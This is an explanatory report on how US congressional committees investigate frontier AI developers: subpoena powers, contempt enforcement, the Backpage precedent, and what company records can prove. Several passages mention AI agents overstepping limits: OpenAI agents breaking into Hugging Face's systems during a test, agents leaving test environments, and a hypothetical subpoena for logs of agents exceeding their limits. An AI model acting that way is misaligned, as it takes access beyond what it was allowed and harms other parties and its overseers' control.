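# Congressional Oversight of Frontier AI Developers: What Investigations Can Establish and Where Legislative Expertise Runs Out

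## What congressional oversight is and how a committee investigates

Congressional oversight is the United States Congress's review of how existing laws operate, how federal agencies act, and whether private companies' conduct calls for new law. It is almost as old as Congress. After a coalition of Native American tribes defeated a US military force in November 1791, the House of Representatives set up a special committee, asked the general and the Secretary of War to testify, and requested the relevant papers from President Washington's administration. Most accounts treat this as the first formal congressional investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their aides.

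The Constitution does not expressly give Congress the power to investigate. The Supreme Court has inferred it from the power to make laws, since legislators need facts to legislate. A congressional demand must therefore have a legislative purpose, meaning a link to some law that Congress might pass. The link can be loose, and an inquiry need not end in a bill. Older definitions of oversight cover only supervision of the executive branch, and Congress designed most of its oversight tools for agencies, but it can also use them to investigate private firms. Since 2021, House rules have expressly allowed committees to send a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over records, to any person or entity in the United States, public or private.

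Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Congress oversees them differently from how it oversees federal agencies. An agency's leaders appear before an appropriations subcommittee every year to discuss its budget. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this kind of routine inspection a "police patrol" in a 1984 model that the Congressional Research Service still uses. They contrasted it with a "fire alarm", where Congress waits for outsiders to report a problem. A private AI company has no annual budget for Congress to approve, so Congress depends heavily on fire alarms to oversee it. The two committee inquiries this report discusses most, into OpenAI in May 2026 and the chip maker Nvidia that November, both followed press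 reports.

### Committees, chairs and the minority

Congress does most of its investigating through committees. House or Senate rules assign each standing (permanent) committee a set of subjects, called its jurisdiction, and the committee cannot compel anyone to answer on matters outside it. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform has the widest remit and may investigate any matter, even one that belongs to another committee. AI spans several committees' jurisdictions. When Congress examined how Nvidia's advanced AI chips had ended up in China, the House committees on Foreign Affairs and Intelligence, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Senate Banking Committee all claimed a role.

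Each committee is chaired by a member of the chamber's majority party, and the other party's senior member on the committee is called the ranking member. The chair decides when the committee meets and which witnesses it hears. In the House, the power to issue subpoenas formally belongs to the committee, acting by majority vote, but a committee may delegate it to its chair, and most have. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients who receive such demands, lists each committee's conditions. The chairs of Oversight and of Ways and Means can sign a subpoena without telling the minority. The chair of Energy and Commerce must notify the ranking member first and, where practicable, consult 72 hours ahead. Armed Services still requires a committee vote. The ranking member alone cannot stop a subpoena on any of these committees.

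Senate rules give the minority more say over subpoenas. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that only two Senate panels, the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, let the chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. On the Banking and Finance committees, the chair needs either the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote, so a united majority can still issue a subpoena. Covington found in June 2025 that the Commerce Committee still required at least one minority member to be present for a subpoena vote, which meant the minority could block a subpoena by staying away. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had been seeking the authority to issue subpoenas on his own.

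Minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out when Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. In the House, they can still call their own witnesses at a hearing the chair has convened, and they get equal time to question witnesses in depositions. They can also ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for a study, or publish a staff report. A federal statute lets small groups of members on two oversight committees demand information without a committee vote, but only from executive agencies, not from companies. The parties' positions reverse when a chamber changes hands, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) says both chambers will do so on 3 January 2027.

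### The instruments, from a letter to a subpoena

| Instrument | Who can start it | Does it bind? | Is the witness under oath? | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request letter | Any member | No | No | The letter, often; the reply, only if someone releases it |
| Staff briefing | Any member or committee can ask | No | No | Rarely |
| Transcribed interview | A committee, normally through its chair | No | Usually not | Only if the committee releases the transcript |
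| Deposition | The chair, on committees with deposition authority | Yes, if a subpoena comes with it | Yes | Only if the committee releases the transcript |
| Public hearing | The chair | Only if a subpoena comes with it | Often; committees differ | Yes, as it happens |
| Subpoena | The chair or a committee vote, depending on the rules | Yes | Yes for a deposition, often for a hearing; not for documents | The committee decides |

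The ranking is by legal force. A ranking by frequency would look quite different, because investigators rely mostly on informal requests and voluntary compliance, and companies answer many requests at least in part. A briefing, in which company officials or lawyers talk to committee aides, usually leaves no transcript, so it is a good way to learn which records exist but a poor source of evidence later.

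A transcribed interview produces a full record, but the witness attends voluntarily and can negotiate the terms. A witness who lies can still be prosecuted, because the federal law against false statements covers any investigation that a committee authorises, even without an oath. Witnesses in these interviews are usually not under oath, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026 in what the committees called a transcribed interview, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

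Until a committee releases the transcript of an interview, the public has only what lawmakers say about it afterwards. Reports of Huang's interview differ on whether he acknowledged that Nvidia's chips had been diverted, a central point for a company facing questions about export controls. Hindustan Times' *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* cites a statement by Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, that Huang now agreed some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. WXXI News reported Meeks as saying that Huang acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips but did not specifically say he believed they were Nvidia's.

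A deposition is private questioning under oath. In the Congress of 2025–26, the chairs of all House standing committees except Rules can order one after consulting the ranking member. Committee lawyers can question the witness with no member of Congress in the room, in rounds of up to an hour for each party. The witness may bring two private lawyers and may refuse a question only to protect a legal privilege. The chair rules on any objection. A Senate committee can take depositions only if the Senate has authorized it to. The Congressional Research Service lists Commerce, Foreign Relations and Homeland Security among the committees that appear to have this authority. Banking is not on the list, so a hearing would be its only way to compel testimony.

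Hearings are public unless members vote to close them on grounds such as national security. Each member has limited time to question a witness, who can use it up with long answers. This is harder to do when a lawyer asks the questions for an hour. The advantage of a hearing is public exposure. Meeks, who wanted Huang to testify publicly, argued that an interview was critical to oversight but no substitute for a hearing.

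A subpoena turns any of these requests for testimony or documents into an obligation. Defying a valid one is an offence, contempt of Congress, though the committee needs prosecutors or a court to enforce the subpoena. Often the threat of one is enough to get a witness to comply. The House chairs first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November. On 12 November they asked instead for a transcribed interview and gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to accept, "or a subpoena will be issued", as The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) reported. Huang came on the date they had named. That evening the Senate Banking Committee, which was to hear Huang in public two days later, announced it would subpoena the Commerce Secretary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

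### What the word "investigation" can mean

Members and reporters use "investigation" for almost any of this. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced one on 23 March 2026 in her office's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026). The trade press described it similarly, as in MLex's *US Senator Warren launches probe of Defense dealings with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

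Anthropic had refused to drop two contractual limits on the Department of Defense's use of Claude, one against mass domestic surveillance and one against fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced its own contract with the department. Although the subject was serious, the investigation Warren opened consisted of two letters, one to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and one to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, requesting answers by 6 April.

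Warren sat on the Armed Services Committee and was ranking member, not chair, of Banking (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok*, 2026). Neither position let her compel a reply. On 6 July Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again. By then the department had agreements with eight companies for classified work, and she complained that it had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She is an interested party, but she is best placed to know whether she got an answer. Her new letter contained ten questions and a 20 July deadline, but it had no more legal force than the previous one.

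Subcommittees have different investigative powers, which a headline about a subcommittee "probe" may not make clear. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which grew out of Harry Truman's wartime inquiry into military contracting, is among the strongest. Its chair can issue subpoenas after notifying the ranking member, and it can take depositions. To issue a subpoena, a subcommittee of House Armed Services needs both the agreement of the full committee's chair and a majority vote, while a subcommittee of Senate Banking needs either its ranking member's agreement or a majority vote.

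James Comer, the Republican chair of House Oversight, also began with a letter. On 8 May 2026 he wrote to Altman about possible conflicts between Altman's personal investments and his running of OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). He asked for a briefing by 22 May from the official who oversees such conflicts, for the company's policies on them, and for all records of a board audit committee that had looked into the matter and never disclosed its findings. As with Warren's letter, Altman could have ignored the request without breaking the law. But OpenAI's lawyers would have known that Comer, unlike Warren, could sign a subpoena the next morning without a vote or notice to the Democrats.

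### What a committee cannot do

Altman's finances were before several bodies that May, and Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* covered three of them. Comer's committee was asking for documents. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company in federal court in Oakland for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Six Republican state attorneys general had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, to examine the conflicts before OpenAI went public. A court can award damages, and a regulator can bring an enforcement action under the laws it administers. A criminal case would need a prosecutor, a charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

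A committee can publish its findings, write legislation, and pass evidence to authorities with powers it lacks, such as convicting someone, imposing a fine or ordering a company to withdraw a product. The House chairs who questioned Huang were also urging Congress to attach four bills on chips and related technology to the annual defence act. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* set the interview within a debate over tougher controls on Nvidia's business.

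A congressional investigation has fewer safeguards than a trial, and no neutral judge presides. A witness keeps the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination but has no right to cross-examine other witnesses or present evidence. In a House hearing, the witness's lawyer may only advise on constitutional rights. A committee's report is best read as a case made by elected politicians, and it deserves about as much confidence as the records and testimony behind it.

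### What happened, what the company knew, what the technology will do

Those records are much more useful for some questions about an AI developer than for others. The easiest question to answer is what happened. For Nvidia, it was whether restricted chips reached China, and by what route. Huang conceded that some American chips had got there but said he did not know how. Shipping and sales records can show this even when a chief executive does not know.

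It is harder to establish what the company knew, which lawmakers described as a central aim of the Nvidia inquiry. That depends on the candour of a few people and on internal messages, which a subpoena can obtain only if someone has kept them. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, said he most often heard Huang say that he did not recall or did not know. Huang also acknowledged that he had routinely deleted messages, including some with President Trump, though he promised to keep them in future.

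A committee investigating an AI developer will also want to know what the technology can do or will do, such as whether a model could carry out a cyberattack unaided or how soon a company will have a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The committee's usual powers help least with these questions, because an oath commits a witness to honesty, but an honest witness can be wrong. Two executives could testify truthfully and give incompatible forecasts. A committee learns more from tests of the system itself and people competent to interpret them, though it may need a subpoena to get the results.

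## What a committee can compel and how it enforces a demand

An AI developer that receives a subpoena has a legal duty to comply if the subpoena is valid and no privilege excuses it. The company generally cannot ask a court in advance whether those conditions hold. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) the Supreme Court relied on it to stop a challenge to a Senate subpoena. To contest the subpoena, the company generally has to refuse, wait for Congress to act against it, and then raise its objections as a defence. Refusal is therefore risky for the company, and it can delay the committee by a year or more.

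If a committee instead subpoenaed a third party for the records, such as the cloud provider that stores a developer's logs, the developer could sue that third party to stop it from complying. President Trump did this with his banks and accounting firm in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020).

### What makes a subpoena valid

A valid subpoena comes from a committee with authority over the subject, serves a legislative purpose, and asks for something pertinent to the inquiry.

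Several witnesses have escaped punishment because a committee exceeded its jurisdiction or broke its own rules, including in three cases described by the Congressional Research Service. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee charged with investigating "lobbying activities" demanded information from an organisation that sold political books. The Supreme Court read "lobbying" to mean direct appeals to Congress, which put the bookseller outside the committee's authority. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Court overturned a contempt conviction because the committee had ignored its own rule on when to question a witness in private. It overturned another in *Gojack v. United States* (1966) because the committee had never held the vote its rules required to open a major investigation. An AI company's lawyers would read the committee's rules first. They would find little to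 use against House Oversight, which has a wide remit, but more against an armed services panel that asked about a consumer chatbot.

The leading case on legislative purpose is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in Teapot Dome, a bribery scandal over oil leases, and it summoned his brother, a private citizen. A lower court sided with the brother, reasoning that the senators wanted to put the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Because Congress could legislate on how the Justice Department was run, the Court presumed that the senators wanted the information to help them do so.

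Later cases set some limits. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court said Congress has no general power to expose private affairs, and in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) it added that Congress cannot take over work that belongs exclusively to the courts or the executive. But judges do not examine the motives behind an inquiry, and a committee need not declare its purpose in advance. In *Eastland*, the Court accepted that investigators will go up some "blind alleys".

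An AI inquiry should meet this test easily. Congress could plainly pass laws on model testing, security or the reporting of accidents, so nearly any question about how a developer handles them would qualify. James Comer's questions about Sam Altman's personal investments come closer to the private affairs that *Watkins* protects, but they would probably qualify too, since Congress could write rules on conflicts of interest at companies like OpenAI. If a chair promised on television to prove a company guilty of a crime, the company's lawyers could quote the promise in court, but it would help them less than it might seem, because courts will not look into motive.

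*Mazars* is the Court's most recent major ruling on the subject, and most of it does not help a private company. House committees had subpoenaed Trump's financial records while he was president. The Court told lower courts to weigh whether Congress needed the president's papers, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden him. The Congressional Research Service reads these four considerations as tailored to presidents, so on that reading an AI developer could not insist on them. Two other passages apply to companies. The Court repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena for law enforcement, and it remarked in passing that recipients "have long been understood" to keep common-law privileges, such as attorney-client privilege.

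Pertinence matters most when a committee tries to punish a refusal. John Watkins, a union organiser, told a House subcommittee about his own past but would not name people who he believed had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because nobody had made clear to him what the subcommittee was investigating or how the questions related to it. Two years later it upheld the conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college teacher who had refused similar questions, partly because the subcommittee questioning him had made its subject plain. A committee can avoid the *Watkins* problem by writing the subject into the subpoena and explaining the connection whenever a witness objects.

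A broad demand can still be valid. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court accepted a subpoena for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on specified subjects, because investigators could not know in advance which papers existed. The same reasoning would help a committee that knew a developer kept incident logs but did not know what the company called them.

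### Criminal contempt

When a witness refuses a valid subpoena, Congress can try to get the information or to punish the refusal through criminal contempt. Todd Garvey, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, treats both as possible aims of contempt in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (2017).

The committee first votes to report the refusal to its chamber, and in practice the full House or Senate then votes on it. The presiding officer certifies the facts to the US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for the district, whose "duty" under 2 U.S.C. 194 is to bring the matter before a grand jury. If the grand jury indicts, the case goes to an ordinary criminal trial, where the prosecutor must show under 2 U.S.C. 192 that the witness "willfully" failed to comply. The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine,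 which general sentencing law caps at $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organisation. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI developer, so the threat of prosecution works better against a named executive.

Convicting a witness does not get the committee the documents. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, refused in 2021 to give papers or testimony to the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol that January. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he served four months in 2024, after the committee had published its report and dissolved.

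Prosecution also depends on the Justice Department, which claims it can choose whether to act even though the statute uses the word "duty". In 2024 the House referred Attorney General Merrick Garland for prosecution, and his department declined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress*.

Congress has hardly changed the contempt statute since 1857, but in 2025 and 2026 the Justice Department became less willing to defend convictions under it. Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser, failed to turn over records or appear for a deposition in March 2022. A jury convicted him in September 2023, and he went to prison early the next year. By the time of his appeal hearing in December 2025, the department had stopped defending the convictions, and only Navarro's lawyer argued, according to MS NOW's *Peter Navarro had a 'very strange' hearing in his contempt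 appeal*. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, still unanimously upheld his convictions on 21 July 2026, AP (2026) reported.

Bannon has done better. In February 2026 prosecutors asked to dismiss his case. In April the Supreme Court set aside the appeals ruling against him, which had called his reliance on lawyers' advice "no defense at all" (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court clears path for Trump's DOJ to dismiss criminal case*). Judge Carl Nichols, who had presided over the trial, refused in August to dismiss the indictment until prosecutors properly explained their request (ABC News, 2026, *Judge declines to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal contempt conviction*). They asked again on 5 November, questioning the fairness of a trial in which circuit precedent had barred Bannon from arguing that he had not acted "willfully" (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Says Bannon Trial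 Was Unfair In Push To Toss Conviction*). The request was before Nichols on 11 November (KBIA, 2026, *Both sides now?*).

That precedent is older than Bannon's case and still binds trial judges in Washington. A jury there could convict an AI executive who withheld logs on a lawyer's advice, but it is less certain that anyone would bring the charge. Democrats will hold the subpoena power from January 2027, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026) noted, but the Justice Department will remain under President Trump. The department's stated reasons in Bannon's case concern a president's former adviser who claimed executive privilege, which an AI company could not claim for its own records. Even so, an administration on good terms with a developer could decline to act on a referral, and the committee could not compel it to prosecute.

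### Civil suits and inherent contempt

A civil suit is the better route for a committee that wants the documents. The committee asks a judge to order the recipient to comply, and no prosecutor has to agree. If the recipient still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose fines that grow until it complies.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can sue in the federal district court in Washington to enforce a subpoena. The committee proposes a resolution, the full Senate votes on it, and the Senate's lawyers file the case. The statute excludes certain disputes with executive branch officials but covers private companies.

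Unlike the Senate, the House has no statute authorising it to sue to enforce a subpoena. It can authorise a suit by resolution or through the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, a panel of five House leaders, three of them from the majority party. House committees have won suits this way, but their right to bring them is less secure. After the House sued in 2019 for the testimony of Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit held that the courts could not hear the case, and the full court reversed. The panel then ruled against the House again, this time because no law gave it a right to sue, and pointed out that Congress had given one to the Senate. The full court agreed to review that ruling too, but McGahn settled and gave a private interview, and the court vacated the ruling.

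The full court's decision that the House has standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, still holds. Whether the House also needs a statute giving it a right to sue remains open, and an AI developer could raise that question even though its dispute would not be between branches of government. The developer might lose, but the argument could take months before a judge considered the subpoena itself.

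Inherent contempt lets the House or Senate enforce a demand itself, without prosecutors or a lawsuit. The chamber votes to have its sergeant-at-arms arrest the witness, holds a hearing, and can detain the witness until he or she complies, though not beyond the end of that Congress. Neither chamber appears to have used the power since the 1930s. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2019) lists reviving it through new internal rules as one option for dealing with uncooperative executive officials.

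Enforcing a demand by arrest might not be quick, because the chief executive of an AI company would have lawyers in court within hours. In *McGrain v. Daugherty*, a deputy sergeant-at-arms arrested the Attorney General's brother in the spring of 1924. The brother immediately challenged the arrest in court, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until January 1927.

### Backpage, the technology company that refused

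The closest precedent for an AI developer is the dispute between the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and Backpage.com, a classified advertising website with a section for "adult" advertisements. In 2015 the subcommittee was studying how traffickers used the internet to sell people for sex, and it wanted to know how Backpage screened the advertisements. A committee would similarly ask an AI developer what harm it knew about, what its internal controls did, and who decided how those controls worked.

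The subcommittee issued a subpoena in July 2015 and replaced it with a narrower one on 1 October. The second contained eight requests, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive, produced a limited set of documents and objected to the rest, arguing that the First Amendment protected the company's handling of advertisements and that the inquiry lacked a proper legislative purpose. *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinion Upholding Subpoena* (Bean, 2020) shows that he had not searched fully for the documents or supplied a privilege log, which lists withheld documents so that the other side can contest each claim of privilege.

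On 29 February 2016 the subcommittee took a resolution to its parent committee, and on 17 March the Senate voted 96–0 to sue. The suit covered only three of the eight requests, Judge Rosemary Collyer noted in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (2016). A short list is easier to defend in court, and these requests were central to the inquiry. On 5 August, just over ten months after the subpoena, Collyer rejected Ferrer's objections and ordered him to comply.

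Ferrer appealed four days later, and the D.C. Circuit briefly paused the order. Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote that the Senate's case looked "unassailable" on the facts as the court presented them, though it also saw tensions with civil liberties and data protection. Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported Ferrer in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016), and lawyers from three large firms signed the *Backpage memo supporting appeal* (2016). The appeal delayed the Senate only briefly. The Supreme Court declined in September 2016 to block the order, Ferrer handed over some of the material, and the subcommittee published its final report in January 2017.

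The appeal continued after the investigation had ended. On 16 May 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that it was moot because the subcommittee no longer wanted anything from Ferrer (Tatel, 2017). Ferrer had argued that the case was not moot because a court could order the subcommittee to return the documents. The court disagreed, holding in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (2017) that the separation of powers bars a court from ordering a congressional committee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing subpoenaed documents.

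The appeals court also vacated Collyer's rulings, at Ferrer's request and without objection from the Senate, according to Bean (2020), *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion*. The Senate got much of what it wanted in this dispute, but the rulings no longer stand as precedent. An AI developer could make most of Ferrer's arguments again, and a judge could find Collyer's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

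A committee also could not count on the same political support. Hardly any senator wanted to be seen protecting a website accused of profiting from child trafficking, but a large AI developer has customers, investors and data centres in many states, and probably supporters in both parties. The legal process would be the same, but the Senate vote needed to start it could be much harder to win.

### The objections an AI developer could raise

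Committees must respect constitutional privileges, but Congress has long maintained that it may choose whether to respect privileges that judges created for use in court. An AI company's objections include both kinds, as well as one based on a statute that doesn't fit neatly into either category.

The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination applies in committee investigations, but the Supreme Court has denied it to corporations for more than a century. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that an employee in charge of a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him. Both rules come from grand jury cases, but there is no obvious reason a company would have more protection before a committee. An executive can still invoke the privilege to refuse to answer questions. He can sometimes withhold personal papers too, if handing them over would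 itself reveal that they exist and are his.

Congress can overcome a personal refusal to testify by granting immunity. A majority of the chamber or two-thirds of the committee must approve, and the Attorney General must receive ten days' notice and can request a further 20-day delay. The witness must then testify, but prosecutors cannot use the testimony or anything derived from it against him, except to prosecute perjury or contempt. Committees hesitate to grant immunity when a prosecution might follow.

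The First Amendment also limits committees, though less firmly. Courts weigh the witness's interest against Congress's need for the information, and the Supreme Court has never relied on the amendment to strike down a congressional subpoena. The amendment has mainly made Congress itself less willing to act. In 1971 the president of CBS, Frank Stanton, refused to hand over unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. A House committee voted to hold him in contempt, but the full House sent the matter back to the committee after members warned of a chilling effect on the press. An AI developer might argue that it makes editorial judgements when it decides what a model may say, but that argument would do little to protect a log of an AI agent breaking into another company's servers.

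Trade secrets are probably what AI developers would most want to protect, but the law gives them little basis for withholding these from a committee. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal officials who disclose confidential business information, but the Congressional Research Service found nothing to suggest that Congress meant the act to apply to itself. Federal courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving them to a committee is not public disclosure.

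By custom, committees can accommodate a company by accepting redactions or examining material behind closed doors. In the House, releasing confidential material from a closed session takes a majority vote. A company that has promised its customers confidentiality may ask for a "friendly subpoena" so that it can say it had no choice. But under the *Backpage* ruling, no court will order a committee to return confidential material or refrain from publishing it. A developer therefore has to settle the terms before it hands anything over, and its bargaining position is strongest while the committee still faces months of litigation to get the documents.

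Attorney-client privilege is less settled. Committees decide each claim themselves, weighing how much they need the material, whether they could get it elsewhere, how strong the claim would be in court, and how cooperative the witness has been. In practice they give a sound claim considerable weight. The remark in *Mazars* about common-law privileges may mean that companies have a legal right to this one before Congress, or it may only describe the custom. The Congressional Research Service leans towards the second reading. The *Backpage* litigation nearly produced an answer, but the appeals court vacated the rulings. Inside Political Law (2017), a law firm's blog, said those rulings might have made the privilege significantly harder for companies to assert.

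Companies often hire lawyers to investigate after something goes wrong. If outside counsel led the review of an AI accident, the developer could claim privilege over the lawyers' report and the interviews behind it. The claim would not cover the underlying events, so the committee could still demand the machine-generated logs. A committee that wants a company's account of an accident should therefore ask separately for the raw records.

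The least settled objection concerns users' conversations with a chatbot. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication or data storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages, except in listed circumstances, which do not include a congressional subpoena. A committee could argue that the act does not bind Congress because it does not mention Congress, an argument that has worked for ordinary confidentiality statutes. The company would reply that this act restricts disclosure to anyone outside its exceptions, not just to the public. Some courts have read it that strictly. In *Facebook v. Wint* (2019), the highest local court in Washington, D.C., held that the act prevented a criminal defendant from obtaining the contents of accounts by subpoena.

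No leading case settles whether Congress is in a better position. The act may not even cover chatbots, since Congress wrote it for email and rented computing, and a chatbot conversation has no second human party. The developer could avoid the dispute by getting its users' consent. A committee could avoid it by requesting only records of the developer's own tests and internal use, because the developer is not holding those messages for a customer.

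### A worked example: a subpoena for incident logs

Suppose the Senate Commerce Committee wants the incident logs of a fictional AI developer, Larkfield. In January 2027 it asks for them by letter and receives a four-page summary. On 3 February it votes to issue a subpoena. One minority member attends, as the committee's 2025 rule required.

The subpoena demands the logs of every incident since 1 January 2026 in which a Larkfield agent exceeded the limits set for it, together with the company's internal reports on each. The committee says in its covering letter that it is considering a law to make such reports compulsory, which addresses both legislative purpose and pertinence. The subpoena goes to the company and to its chief executive by name. In the table, Larkfield fights as hard as Backpage did. The steps up to April are invented, and each step from July onwards comes the same number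 of days after the subpoena as it did in Ferrer's case.

| Date | Step | Days since the subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2027 | The committee votes and issues the subpoena | 0 |
| 3 March 2027 | Larkfield delivers some reports and objects to the other demands | 28 |
| 24 March 2027 | The committee overrules the objections in writing and sets a new deadline | 49 |
| 7 April 2027 | The deadline passes | 63 |
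| Early July 2027 | The committee considers a resolution to sue | 151 |
| 21 July 2027 | The Senate votes to sue | 168 |
| 9 December 2027 | A judge orders Larkfield to produce the logs | 309 |
| September 2028 | The appeals court disposes of the case | 593 |

The judge would probably reject Larkfield's trade secrets claim and any argument that Congress has no right to ask. She might let the company withhold its lawyers' report, and could avoid ruling on the Stored Communications Act if the committee agreed to exclude conversations with customers from its demand. Larkfield would have the hardest time withholding the logs of its own tests.

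The company would also have reasons to settle before December. Its best time to offer a deal is probably between the March objections and the Senate vote in July, when it could propose letting committee lawyers read the logs at its offices with the source code removed. The committee might well accept, because by the time it won in court, some of the logs would be nearly two years old and Larkfield may have already replaced the models they cover. If the two sides reached no deal and the judge ruled for the committee, an appeal would not by itself suspend her order. Larkfield would have to persuade the appeals court to pause it, and Ferrer obtained only a brief pause.

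A House committee could save some time by getting approval to sue from the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group instead of waiting for a floor vote. But arguing over whether the House may sue at all would probably use up that time, and perhaps more, and the committee's subpoena would lapse when the Congress ends in January 2029.

Criminal contempt would be slower still. Navarro was convicted 18 months after his scheduled deposition. The same interval from Larkfield's first deadline would put a verdict in September 2028 if the Justice Department agreed to prosecute, and the committee would still not have the logs. The committee might do better to send a second subpoena in February to an outside firm that had reviewed the incidents for Larkfield. That firm would have less reason to spend a year in court, though Larkfield could sue to stop it from complying.

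## What records an AI developer holds and what each can prove

A committee that won a dispute like the one over Larkfield's logs would still have to work out what the logs proved. Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist, sorts the conclusions of oversight reports into findings of fact about the past, judgements about past events, predictions and recommendations. The Congressional Research Service suggests that committees use this list to refine their goals and plan how to reach them. An AI developer's records are more useful for findings of fact than for predictions, because most of them cover what one version of a model did in one setting.

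| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and board papers | Who received a warning, and when | That the warning was right | A lawyer or investigator, with an engineer to explain the jargon |
| Safety policies and release decisions | Whether the company followed its own rules | That the rules were strict enough | A lawyer, with someone who knows how the tests work |
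| Raw evaluation results | How a model did on certain tasks in a certain set-up | How it will do elsewhere | A researcher who runs such tests |
| Agent activity logs | Which commands an agent ran, and what came back | Why it ran them | A security engineer with search software |
| Chains of thought | What the model wrote before it acted | That the text contains all its reasoning | An AI safety researcher |
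| Training and compute records | What the company trained, when, and with how much computing | What abilities resulted | A machine-learning engineer |
| Model weights | Which model the company had on a given date | Almost anything else, until someone runs them | An engineering team with the right hardware |
| Access to the running model | What that version does under test | What an earlier version did | People who design evaluations |
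| Testimony | What a person saw, did and believed | Anything the person never knew | A questioner who has read the records first |

### Messages, board papers and release decisions

Internal messages are usually the best evidence of what a company knew. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that an agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, has left its test environment. If the manager replies, the exchange proves that the manager knew of the claim by that date, but not that it was true. A lack of messages proves little, since people also talk in person and some delete their messages, as Jensen Huang said he had.

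Board papers show what executives told the directors. A committee can compare them with engineers' messages from the same week to see whether a warning became milder before it reached the board. But minutes are often brief, and lawyers may claim privilege over some of the papers.

A committee should ask a company early to keep its records. The Levin Center's *Handling Objections to the Production of Requested Information* (2020), a tip sheet for congressional investigators, suggests warning companies that wilfully destroying records can lead to criminal obstruction or contempt proceedings. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general then demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the incident, The Next Web reported.

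A committee can check a company's conduct against its safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity capability. When OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, might have reached that level, it tightened security for all work on the model. OpenAI disclosed that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met the new requirements. A committee could test that claim against OpenAI's job-scheduling records, which should show which jobs stopped and when they restarted. Messages might show who asked for exceptions. Together, these records could prove that the company kept its rule, but judging whether the rule was strict enough takes technical expertise.

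### Test results and the system card

A system card is the developer's summary of its tests. The raw results include each task and attempt, the model's full output, the score and the settings. A committee needs the raw results whenever a summary figure could have more than one explanation.

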